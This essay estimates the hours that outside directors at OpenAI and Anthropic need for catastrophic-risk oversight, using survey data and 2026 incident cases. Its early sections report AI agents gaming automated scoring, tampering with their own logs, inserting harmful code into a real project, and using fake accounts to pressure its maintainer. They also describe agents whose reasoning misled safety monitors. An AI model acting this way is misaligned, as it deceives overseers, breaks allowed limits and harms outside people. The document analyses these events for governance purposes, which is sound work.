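METR, the evaluation nonprofit, and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. It ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's to 37, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the report's opening, which appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, records of what the agents wrote and did.

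OpenAI asked METR to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so its main work did not cover the warnings in May and June. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics thought METR had too little time and access. Anthropic later gave METR far longer for a similar investigation, initially eight weeks with an option to extend.

The investigators changed the explanation of the incident in only six days. In July OpenAI had described models fixated on finding the solutions to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scoring. The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions, which is more worrying for a director because many safeguards depend on accurate logs. The outside report was therefore worth reading alongside OpenAI's own,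 although a director with limited time could reasonably have read only its main findings.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test and stopped the test within an hour. In 10 of 122 runs, models had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Nine involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

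UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the test did not reflect how customers use the models. The test still raised the question of whether the model knew it was acting against real people, which mattered for Anthropic's directors. The institute could not answer this when it published its findings on August 4. Anthropic promised its own inquiry in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

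The fuller answers came 11 weeks later, on October 23. UK AISI published a long technical investigation and a shorter post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. At least one more report may follow, since UK AISI has given METR the transcripts for an independent review.

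In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also often continued in situations where it stated, when asked separately, that continuing would harm real people. Most of the other models tested showed the same inconsistency to some degree.

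This finding matters beyond a single incident because such reasoning can also mislead a monitoring system. In a September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its new monitors would have missed one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the incident as having no real stakes. A director who had earlier accepted monitoring as a strong safeguard would have to reconsider that judgement, which takes time even if no new model is up for release.

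The September assessment also shows why directors may have to return to an incident they thought they understood. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into real systems during tests. It described them as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards carrying on. By then it had widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and reported a fourth incident, from January.

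There seems to be no public account of what Anthropic told its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the UK test. Both bodies should at least have received the August Risk Report, with its higher rating of alignment risk. OpenAI's SSC had a smaller interest in the test because one run involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Releases that the SSC delayed

A disputed release can also require a second round of work. The clearest examples are the two formal requests for a delay that SSC chair Zico Kolter described at the Musk trial (Lopatto and Field, The Verge live coverage, 2026). Both sides finished presenting their cases on May 13 (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), shortly after he spoke.

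Kolter did not identify the models or say how long the delays lasted. If both requests came after September 2024, when OpenAI announced that the committee could delay releases, they average a little over one a year. The actual spacing could be quite different, and the committee may have become more or less willing to use this power.

Kolter also said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. A request for a delay can set many of them to work, and the committee then has to read what they produce. Four hours is a reasonable allowance for this, with an hour and a half to read about 7,000 words of new evidence and two and a half hours for another meeting. This time is in addition to the earlier estimate for a release, which covers only one round.

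### A letter from three dismissed employees

Staff concerns can also reach directors outside the regular channels. On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter they had sent to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press and said they had worked with outsiders only as their jobs required. They argued that their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns.

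They asked OpenAI to keep its promise of continuing access for outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts under clear rules.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The public does not know exactly what information was involved or who received it, so an outsider can't settle the dispute. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly.

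The letter is four pages long and takes less than 20 minutes to read, but a fair response takes longer. A conscientious director would want to read the company's investigation, hear from managers and perhaps the researchers, and find out whether other employees now feel less free to speak. The director would also need to know about the Hugging Face incident, because Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of that incident. According to the letter, Mikita Balesni discussed his work with board members, so some directors may have witnessed part of what they were being asked to judge.

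### The 90-day review of 2024

Soon after it was formed, the SSC did its largest known piece of work, a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security processes that ended with recommendations to the full board. OpenAI published the recommendations in September 2024 and said it was adopting them. They covered independent oversight, security, openness about safety work, cooperation with outside organisations and a single framework for developing and monitoring models. The committee also reviewed the criteria and test results for the decision to release the o1 model.

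OpenAI has not published how many hours the members spent on the 90-day review. At three hours a week of reading and meetings, each member would have spent about 39 hours over roughly 13 weeks. Two hours a week would give 26 hours, and five would give 65. These rates are assumptions, but a director probably could not usefully cover five such broad subjects in much less than two hours a week.

Reviews on this scale are probably rare. OpenAI's current work on its incident response could become a smaller review of this kind if the committee examines it closely.

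### From cases to yearly hours

The reading times below use the earlier pace of 4,800 words an hour. Most word counts are estimated from character counts, at 6.8 characters a word. The count for the METR and Redwood report assumes 350 words a page, and the letter's count is rough.

| Document | Words | Hours to read in full |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's technical report | 15,500 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI's shorter summary | 5,000 | 1.0 |
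| METR and Redwood's report | 32,000 | 6.6 |
| UK AISI's first public account | 2,600 | 0.6 |
| UK AISI's October investigation | 18,000 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic's September assessment | 19,000 | 4.0 |
| The dismissed employees' letter | 1,400 | 0.3 |

The Hugging Face case is the best model for a major incident. A director might need an hour for the first briefing, which has to come quickly because some legal deadlines for reporting incidents are only days long. Five weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure and its report, so weekly updates of 45 minutes would have taken just under four hours. Reading the company's report in full and a third of the outside one takes about five and a half hours, and a final meeting takes two and a half, the same as for a major release. The total is about 13 hours.

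If the director reads the whole outside report and the final meeting takes eight hours, the total rises to about 23 hours. Only the document lengths and the five weeks come from the case, and the number and length of the meetings are assumptions.

A smaller incident or a staff complaint might take a director four hours, with one for a briefing, two for reading about 10,000 words and one for discussion. In those two hours, the director could read half of the UK institute's October investigation, or the employees' letter and a fairly long file on their dismissal.

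| Type of case | Hours each | Quiet year | Middle year | Very bad year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major incident | 13 (23 in a very bad year) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller incident or staff complaint | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Release formally delayed | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Full review of safety processes | 39 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total hours | | 4 | 25 | about 85 |

The number of cases is the weakest part of this estimate. One major incident a year seems plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least one in 2026, but a single year is poor evidence of a trend. If major incidents are rare, a typical year takes 12 hours instead of 25. More capable agents running longer tasks could just as easily make incidents more frequent. The 25-hour figure fits the SSC better than Anthropic's directors, who have no formal power to delay a release. Without the time for a disputed release, the middle estimate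 for Anthropic's directors is 21 hours a year.

### When incidents arrive together

Twenty-five hours a year averages only about half an hour a week, but the work is not spread evenly. If each of the four cases in the middle year is equally likely to start in any month, there is a 43% chance that at least two start in the same month.

In practice the chance is probably higher, because the cases are connected. When one company discloses an incident, others have a reason to search their own records, and the same weakness may exist in several places. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute all had tests that spilled into the real world. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the failures differed, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the test properly.

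August was a difficult month for the SSC. While the Hugging Face review was under way, OpenAI paused some training because of its Astra model's cyber abilities. The Financial Times also reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk. OpenAI denied this and said that its specialists all reported to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Whichever account is right, the committee needed to know who was now responsible for the assessments it relied on.

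The two reports on Hugging Face, 128 pages in total, came out on August 26, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run two days later. Under the assumptions above, the final reading, weekly update and closing meeting would take a director almost nine hours. Whether the SSC also reviewed the restart is not public. If it did, another two hours of reading and a normal meeting would bring the total to more than 13 hours. Managers may well have shared drafts earlier, which would have helped, but a director with two hours a week for this work would still have had to do more than six weeks' worth in one week.

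The weeks around the start of October were also busy. OpenAI alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaving agents, dismissed the three researchers and received a subpoena from California's attorney general. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers' letter followed a week later. Lawyers and managers would have done most of this work, but all of it was relevant to whether the SSC could trust what it was told.

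### Cases that stay private

This estimate can include only public cases, which are not a representative sample. Some incidents are missing because nobody has found them yet. Anthropic's fourth case happened in January, but the company did not identify it until August. Other incidents are known only inside a company. Nolan reports that OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it.

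Disputed releases are even easier to miss, because an unannounced delay looks like a longer development schedule. The SSC's two formal requests became known through a lawsuit. In the same trial, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told others it did not need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The model was released in 2023, more than two years before the claim was heard in court. The claim remains an allegation, and the jury sided with Altman in the case overall.

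The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the public number, so the estimated yearly total is too low. But the cases that become public are probably more serious than average, so the estimated hours per case may be too high for those that stay private. A director might deal with many of those in a ten-minute item at a regular meeting. The undercount seems likely to matter more at a company that has just searched its old records, as Anthropic did, because each new discovery may force directors to reconsider an earlier judgement.

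## How many hours outside directors have

An ordinary outside director at a frontier AI developer probably has about 20 hours a year for catastrophic risk, and a member of a dedicated safety committee about 70. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Several organisations ask directors how much total time they spend on board work, but nobody appears to have measured what share of it goes to catastrophic risk, so the share used here is a judgement.

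### What directors report

The best-known US figures come from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body that surveys directors every year. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reported that the time an independent director spends on the role had risen over a decade from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting year. NACD (2014) reported an average of 278 hours from a survey of more than 1,000 directors. Cydney Posner, writing on the law firm Cooley's blog, cites a 2015 survey, probably also NACD's, that put the average at 248 hours, up from nearly 191 in 2005. An increase to 300 hours is about 21% from the 2015 figure but 8% from the 2014 one. The 30-hour difference between the two surveys probably reflects who answered, since directors' work is unlikely to have shrunk that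 much in a year.

There seems to be no public figure for directors' hours in 2026. NACD (2026) surveyed 192 people who serve on or support public company boards, but it shares the results only with members, and its public summary doesn't include hours.

A survey by the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2024) gives averages of 242 hours a year for directors of public companies and 148 for directors of private ones. An undated edition of the same survey gives 321 and 150. Its overall average of 278 hours matches the one that the 2024 edition gives for the previous year, so the undated figures are from 2023.

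Most of the gap comes from differences between the two samples. The 2023 averages come from a follow-up survey of only 95 directors. For 321 and 150 hours to average out at 278, about three-quarters of those directors must have served on public company boards, so the 321 figure is based on about 71 people. The 2024 figure of 242 is based on about 460. Wording may also have mattered, because in 2023 Spencer Stuart asked about each director's most complex board. The work probably didn't shrink, since 70% of the directors in the 2024 survey said their hours had gone up.

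| Survey | Year | Who answered | Hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NACD | 2014 | More than 1,000 directors | 278 |
| Survey reported by Posner | 2015 | Not stated | 248 |
| Spencer Stuart | 2023 | 95 directors | 321 public, 150 private |
| Spencer Stuart | 2024 | 751 US directors | 242 public, 148 private |
| NACD, reported by Sikora | 2025 | Not stated | More than 300 |

All of these figures are directors' own estimates, and directors who want to seem conscientious have a reason to round up. The estimates can also be rough. In *Time Commitment*, a global survey by Egon Zehnder, another search firm, most respondents put one directorship at 20 to 40 days a year, give or take another 20 days. Even without that margin, the range is 160 to 320 hours at eight hours a day.

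A reasonable central figure for a public company director is 270 hours, about halfway between Spencer Stuart's 242 and NACD's 300, with a range of 242 to 321. Public company figures fit OpenAI better than private company figures do, even though its shares are not publicly traded, because few private companies are nearly as large or as closely watched.

These surveys measure how much time directors spend, but a director can work longer in a bad month, and some could do so all year. Sikora argues that there are practical limits to this, because a director who works many more hours may no longer seem independent of management. Boards have not grown to spread the work over more people. The average board in the Russell 3000, an index of US public companies, has had about ten members since at least 2017.

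### What the rest of the board's work takes

Directors spend part of their board time on travel and public events, which don't help them study a safety report. Posner reports that directors in the 2015 survey spent 73 hours in meetings, 61 reading, 38 travelling, 30 talking informally with managers, 19 on their own education and 8 representing the company in public. Travel and public events took 46 of the 248 hours, or 18.5%. Travel may take less time now that more boards meet online. In the Private Directors Association's *Private Company Governance in 2026*, directors of private companies reported seven to nine meetings a year, some in person and some virtual.

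Committee work takes a much larger share of directors' time. In 2023 Spencer Stuart asked directors how many hours a month they spent on each of the three main committees, including preparation. Among public company directors, 43% of audit committee members spent six hours or more, compared with 27% on pay committees and 15% on nominating committees. The firm published the answers in bands, so I estimated the averages by using the middle of each band, and 12 hours for "10+". This gives about 71 hours a year for audit, 55 for pay and 45 for nominating, with a mean of 57.

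The estimate assumes that an ordinary director sits on two such committees, which takes about 115 hours. At a typical public company, about ten directors share 11 to 12 seats on the main committees, an average of little more than one each. But Anthropic had only four outside directors in October, so each probably has more committee work than usual. If an ordinary director sat on one committee instead of two, the middle estimate below would rise from 21 hours to about 33.

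Directors spend the rest of their time on the full board's work, where catastrophic risk competes with every other topic. *Three Areas Where Boards Spend Their Time But Don't See Results*, by O'Kelley, Fields and colleagues, reports how 919 directors ranked nine activities by the time their boards had spent on them. Strategic planning and company-wide risk reviews ranked highest. Strategy was in the top two for 85% of directors, and planning for the next chief executive was for 35%.

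Directors want to spend even more time on strategy. In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 70% said it needed more discussion, the highest share for any subject, and 41% said the same of AI. Most of those who named AI probably meant how their own companies should use it.

Anthropic's directors also now have the work of running a listed company. In March 2026, NACD told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, that directors were spending more time on companies' filings with the commission.

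None of these surveys shows what percentage of a board's time goes to risk. If the nine activities that O'Kelley and colleagues listed took equal time, each would get 11%. Risk reviews ranked near the top, so they might take 20% at an ordinary company, but that would include cyberattacks on the company, lawsuits, regulation and many other risks. A frontier AI developer has more reason than most companies to discuss risk, so the estimate assumes that catastrophic risk alone gets 20% of the full board's time, with a range of 10% to 30%. The 20% figure is a judgement, and it affects the result more than any of the survey figures do.

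| Ordinary outside director, hours a year | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All board work (surveys) | 242 | 270 | 321 |
| Travel and public events (18.5%, from the 2015 survey) | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Two ordinary committees (derived; number assumed) | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Left for the full board | 82 | 105 | 147 |
| Share for catastrophic risk (judgement) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Available for catastrophic risk | 8 | 21 | 44 |

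The middle figure is about what a director would spend if the board discussed catastrophic risk for an hour at each of eight meetings. At the 2015 ratio of reading to meetings, the director would also spend about seven hours reading. That leaves six hours for talking to staff and keeping up with the field. Eight meetings a year is normal for a large company. According to *Balancing Time And Responsibilities As Work Piles On*, an article on the website of the company director Betsy Atkins, 52% of S&P 500 boards met six to nine times in 2018.

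The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly spend an hour on catastrophic risk at every meeting, but this is much less plausible for Alphabet's board, which has many other businesses to oversee. If Alphabet's board spent 15 minutes on the subject at each of eight meetings, and directors prepared in proportion, each director would spend about five hours a year on it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

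Of the three developers, only OpenAI is known to have published its directors' hours. It did so because US nonprofits must report each director's average weekly hours to the tax authorities. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists every outside director then on the board at five hours a week. Over a full year that is 260 hours, close to the central figure from the surveys.

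The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five hours are probably a round estimate entered for everyone. The return gives the same figure for people with very different jobs, including Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and directors with no seat on that committee. OpenAI also attributed all of the time to the nonprofit, although its related organisations paid all of the directors' fees.

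The figure of five hours a week is probably too low for SSC members for part of 2024. The committee's 90-day review that year might have taken three hours a week by itself, leaving only two for all other board business. The return also describes the committee before the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general strengthened its powers.

OpenAI's pay for outside directors suggests that the company expects a serious commitment, but it doesn't show how many hours they work. The tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that outside directors received nothing in 2023 and up to about $144,000 each in 2024. Three of them received $140,000 each, or about $540 an hour if they worked 260 hours. Their annual pay was about four times the median cash fee of $35,500 that the Private Directors Association reports for directors of private companies.

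Anthropic does not have to report its directors' hours, because that duty applies to nonprofits. Listed companies must tell shareholders each year how often the board and its main committees met, so Anthropic's first meeting figures will probably appear in 2027.

In October, two of Anthropic's four outside directors made up its whole safety and risk committee. Anthropic's prospectus describes it as a "controlled company", which exempts it from Nasdaq's rules on independent pay and nominating committees but not from the rule on audit committees. After a transition period of up to a year, its audit committee must have at least three independent members. Unless Anthropic appoints another independent director, at least one of the two on the safety and risk committee will also have to serve on the audit committee, which is usually the most time-consuming of the three main committees.

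The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust may have more time for safety than most directors. An unnamed source told the reporter Cory Weinberg that the trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. At OpenAI's apparent hourly rate, $200,000 would pay for about 370 hours, but the trust may pay more per hour. Trustees don't serve on audit or pay committees, so the figure for a safety committee member is probably a better estimate of their time than the figure for an ordinary director.

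### Hours for a safety committee member

A director on a dedicated safety committee can spend the committee's hours on safety, plus a share of the full board's. No survey covers such committees. Of the three committees Spencer Stuart asked about, the audit committee is the closest match, since its members also have to check managers' technical work and rely partly on outside experts. The middle estimate therefore uses the audit committee's 71 hours, and the low estimate uses the nominating committee's 45. The high estimate is 120 hours, or ten a month, because 18% of audit committee members at public companies reported spending at least that many.

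OpenAI's SSC also handles everyday safety problems, so the estimate assumes that three-quarters of the committee's time goes to catastrophic risk, with a range of 50% to 90%. It also assumes that the member sits on one ordinary committee instead of two.

| Safety committee member, hours a year | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All board work (surveys) | 242 | 270 | 321 |
| Travel and public events | 45 | 50 | 59 |
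| One ordinary committee | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Safety committee (derived from other committees) | 45 | 71 | 120 |
| Left for the full board | 95 | 92 | 85 |
| Safety committee time on catastrophic risk (50%, 75%, 90%) | 23 | 53 | 108 |
| Full board time on catastrophic risk (10%, 20%, 30%) | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Available for catastrophic risk | about 32 | about 71 | about 134 |

The middle figure is about 80 minutes a week, compared with less than 25 minutes for an ordinary director. It is just over a quarter of the 260 hours a year that OpenAI reported, which seems low for someone whose main job on the board is safety. An SSC member who sits on no other committee would have another 57 hours a year, and spending all of them on catastrophic risk would raise the total to nearly 130.

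Directors' personal circumstances could easily affect how many hours they have as much as their committee seats do. A retired member such as Paul Nakasone or Nicole Seligman can probably find an extra day before a release more easily than Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis. The surveys combine retired and working directors, so the middle figure may understate the hours Nakasone and Seligman have and overstate Narasimhan's.

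## Hours needed against hours available

A member of a dedicated safety committee has about 71 hours a year to oversee catastrophic-risk decisions. A member who reads the catastrophic-risk chapters of each document, not just the summary, needs about 110 hours at Anthropic or about 75 at OpenAI. An ordinary outside director has about 21 hours, which isn't enough even to read all the summaries and attend the meetings.

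### The formula

The hours needed in a year are:

H = Σ n × (w × s ÷ r + b + d) + I + K

The sign Σ means that the calculation is repeated for each type of review and the results are added up. The symbols are:

- H: hours one director needs in a year
- n: number of reviews of a given type in a year
- w: words in the document under review
- s: share of those words that the director reads
- r: words read per hour, including time for charts, notes and cross-references
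- b: hours of briefing per review, including questions to managers
- d: hours of deliberation per review, without managers present
- I: hours a year on incidents and disputed releases
- K: hours a year spent keeping up with the field

Anthropic's Risk Reports of February and August 2026 average about 46,000 words, not the 35,000 assumed earlier. The February report has 102 pages and, going by its character count, about 32,000 words. The August report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), or about 59,000 words at the same density. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the August report "a rough one to fully get through" and found almost all of it new, so the calculation includes no time saving for people who have read earlier Risk Reports.

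Two of the assumed system card lengths also change. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* puts the Opus 4.8 card at 244 pages, slightly more than assumed. The Opus 5 card is shorter, at about 193 pages and 45,000 words. Its core is 42 pages, almost exactly the average of the four cards measured earlier. With these changes, the 13 cards average 50,000 words. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends on page 17, so a full version probably has about 8,000 words, not 12,000.

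There is no estimate yet of how much time directors need to keep up with the field. Directors in the 2015 survey spent 19 hours a year on their own education across all the subjects a board covers. An hour a month on AI risk alone seems a modest allowance for a field that changes this fast.

### The inputs

In the table, measured values come straight from a document or a count. Inferred values are converted from measured ones, such as from characters to words. Assumed values are judgements. "Low" and "high" refer to the effect on the total, so the fastest reading rate is in the low column.

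| Symbol | Input | Low | Middle | High | Status | Section it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n | Risk Reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | Measured | Policies and laws |
| n | Policy versions | 5 | 5 | 5 | Measured | Policies and laws |
| n | System cards | 13 | 13 | 13 | Measured | How much to read |
| n | Short items | 7 | 7 | 7 | Inferred | Policies and laws |
| w | Words in a Risk Report | 46,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 | Inferred | This one |
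| w | Words in a system card | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Inferred, partly assumed | This one |
| w | Words in a policy version | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Inferred | This one |
| r | Words per hour | 11,400 | 4,800 | 2,400 | Assumed | Reading time |
| b | Briefing, major review | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Assumed | Briefing and deliberation |
| d | Deliberation, major review | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | Assumed | Briefing and deliberation |
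| b | Briefing, minor review | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Assumed | Briefing and deliberation |
| d | Deliberation, minor review | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | Assumed | Briefing and deliberation |
| b + d | Short item, including reading | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed | This one |
| I | Incidents, Anthropic | 4 | 21 | 78 | Assumed, from cases | Incidents |
| K | Keeping up | 6 | 12 | 24 | Assumed | This one |

The share read, s, depends on the depth of reading:

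| Document | Summary | Core | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk Report | 4% | 85% | 100% |
| System card | 2% | 14% | 100% |
| Policy, complete rewrite | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Policy, smaller change | 2.5% | 22% | 100% |

The core of a Risk Report is everything except its contents list and appendices. The core of a system card is about 20% of its words, or about 14% if a returning reader skips 30% of that core as familiar. For a smaller policy change, the core is about five changed pages.

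A review counts as major if it concerns a Risk Report, the complete rewrite of the policy in February, or one of the seven models that Anthropic did not describe as behind its existing ones. Reviews of the other six models and the four smaller policy changes count as minor. The high value for a major review is four hours of meetings. This is an average for a year in which about a quarter of major reviews involve a new kind of danger and take eight hours each.

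The middle value allows an hour for questions, enough for about 12 at five minutes each, which may be too few. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, which would take more than two hours at the same pace. But that was an expert review, and a director doesn't have to go into as much detail.

### A year at Anthropic

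At core reading, for example, the two Risk Reports take 2 × (46,000 × 0.85 ÷ 4,800 + 1.5 + 1), or about 21 hours. Each line of the table gives the middle value first, with the low and high values in brackets. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Hours a year | Summary | Core | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 Risk Reports | 6 (2–10) | 21 (9–41) | 24 (10–46) |
| 1 policy rewrite | 3 (1–4) | 4 (2–7) | 4 (2–7) |
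| 4 smaller policy changes | 4 (2–10) | 5 (3–13) | 11 (5–23) |
| 7 short items | 4 (2–7) | 4 (2–7) | 4 (2–7) |
| Incidents | 21 (4–78) | 21 (4–78) | 21 (4–78) |
| Keeping up | 12 (6–24) | 12 (6–24) | 12 (6–24) |
| Total without releases | 49 (17–133) | 67 (25–170) | 76 (28–186) |
| 7 major releases | 19 (8–31) | 28 (11–48) | 90 (38–174) |
| 6 minor releases | 7 (4–18) | 15 (7–33) | 69 (29–140) |
| Total with releases | 75 (28–182) | 110 (43–251) | 234 (95–500) |

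The total with releases is the better estimate of how much time directors need. The total without them covers what Anthropic's policy puts before directors, plus incidents and staying informed. Directors have no formal part in releases, but a release is when a dangerous model would reach the public, so a director who never looks at one oversees only part of the company's catastrophic-risk decisions.

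The low and high totals are extremes. A director would reach the high total only by reading at a newcomer's pace and sitting through long meetings in a very bad year for incidents. The middle values are more useful, though several could easily be off by 50%.

A director who reads only the summaries already spends most of the hours that core reading would take, because meetings, incidents and keeping up take the same time at either depth. Core reading adds only about 34 hours a year. Full reading adds another 125 hours, nearly all of it on system cards, and much of that time would go to benchmark scores and model welfare.

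A director can cut the core total slightly, to about 96 hours, by spending less time on the six minor releases. Reading only their summaries saves 7.5 hours, and skipping the meetings about them saves another six. Anthropic publishes even shorter accounts of some of these models on its Transparency Hub. The one for Sonnet 5.5 covers the catastrophic-risk results in about 450 words, which takes less than six minutes to read.

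The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have a similar workload. If four one-hour briefings replace the board's four noncompliance updates, the trustees' total with core reading and without releases is about 69 hours. An external review would add about three hours of reading, though thezvi notes that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### A year at OpenAI

OpenAI's SSC has fewer documents to read, but all eight of its assumed releases count as major reviews because the committee can delay a launch. The calculation uses the earlier assumption of 19,000 words for a full card, with a core about as long as Anthropic's. It also includes one revision of the *Preparedness Framework*, assumed to be as long as Anthropic's policy.

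| Hours a year | Summary | Core | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 major releases (6–12) | 22 (7–53) | 32 (10–83) | 52 (16–143) |
| 1 framework revision (0–1) | 3 (0–4) | 4 (0–7) | 4 (0–7) |
| 4 monitoring reports | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) | 2 (1–4) |
| Incidents and disputed releases | 25 (4–85) | 25 (4–85) | 25 (4–85) |
| Keeping up | 12 (6–24) | 12 (6–24) | 12 (6–24) |
| Total | 63 (18–170) | 75 (21–203) | 95 (27–263) |

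The middle total is more likely too low than too high. If managers send the committee internal reports that double its core reading, it needs another 12 hours. If it also reviewed OpenAI's August pause in training and the restart later that month, it needed about eight more hours.

### Which combinations fit

The next table compares the middle totals with the hours available. The last column is for a safety committee member who sits on no other committee and spends all 57 hours this frees on catastrophic risk. The inputs are too rough for differences of less than five hours to be meaningful.

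| Work | Hours needed | Ordinary director (21) | Safety committee member (71) | Member with no other committee (128) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic without releases, summary | 49 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic without releases, core | 67 | No | Too close to call | Yes |
| Anthropic without releases, full | 76 | No | Too close to call | Yes |
| Anthropic with releases, summary | 75 | No | Too close to call | Yes |
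| Anthropic with releases, core | 110 | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic with releases, full | 234 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, summary | 63 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, core | 75 | No | Too close to call | Yes |
| OpenAI, full | 95 | No | No | Yes |

An ordinary director doesn't have time to do a committee member's job, which is why boards create committees. Even reading just the core of Anthropic's two Risk Reports and attending the meetings on them would use all 21 available hours. An ordinary director could instead read the summaries of both reports and handle one small policy change and the seven short items, but only in a quiet year, with four hours spent on incidents and six on keeping up to date.

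A committee member at Anthropic has just about enough time for what the policy requires, but not enough to review releases as well. A member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has roughly enough time, provided the committee has no more than about eight releases to review. The OpenAI result is more encouraging than it may look, because the SSC is the body that can stop a release.

The obvious remedy is to keep safety committee members off other committees. This would be harder at Anthropic, which has few outside directors to share its committee work.

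Companies could instead ask directors for more days. Most respondents to Egon Zehnder's survey said a board chair's job takes 40 to 60 days a year. A committee member who worked 50 eight-hour days would have 130 more hours than the average director. If all the extra time went to catastrophic risk, the member would have about 200 hours for it in total, which is more than enough for core reading but not enough for full reading. There is little sign that companies are paying for this much extra time. Median pay for directors of US public companies rose only 3% in 2025, according to NACD's *Public Company Director Pay Rises 3% as Board Expectations Expand* (2026).

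### What moves the total most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their middle values, starting from the 110 hours for core reading at Anthropic.

| Input changed | Change that lowers the total | Total | Change that raises it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading depth | Summary | 75 | Full | 234 |
| System cards | None | 67 | 26 | 152 |
| Incidents | 4 hours | 93 | 78 hours | 167 |
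| Words per hour | 11,400 | 88 | 2,400 | 148 |
| Meeting length | Low values | 90 | High values | 140 |
| Alignment chapter | – | – | Included in the core | 144 |
| Risk Reports | – | – | 4 a year | 131 |
| Keeping up | 6 hours | 104 | 24 hours | 122 |
| Familiar text skipped | 50% | 104 | 15% | 114 |

Reading depth affects the total hours far more than any other factor, and it is a choice that better research could not settle. Deciding which chapters every director must read will affect the total more than any plausible improvement in reading speed. Whether reading a summary is legally sufficient is a separate question.

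Of the changes in the table, only leaving out every release brings the total below 71 hours. A specialist's reading pace saves 22 hours, which is not enough. At OpenAI, where the gap is smaller, the same pace saves about eight hours and brings the total to 67. A machine learning researcher such as Zico Kolter may therefore have enough time for the job when a colleague without that background does not.

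Incidents are the largest source of uncertainty that doesn't come from someone's choice. The hours estimated for them may also be too low, because directors may have to return to a case. After Anthropic disclosed its first three test incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar published a follow-up letter asking, among other things, whether those three were the only ones, which they were not.

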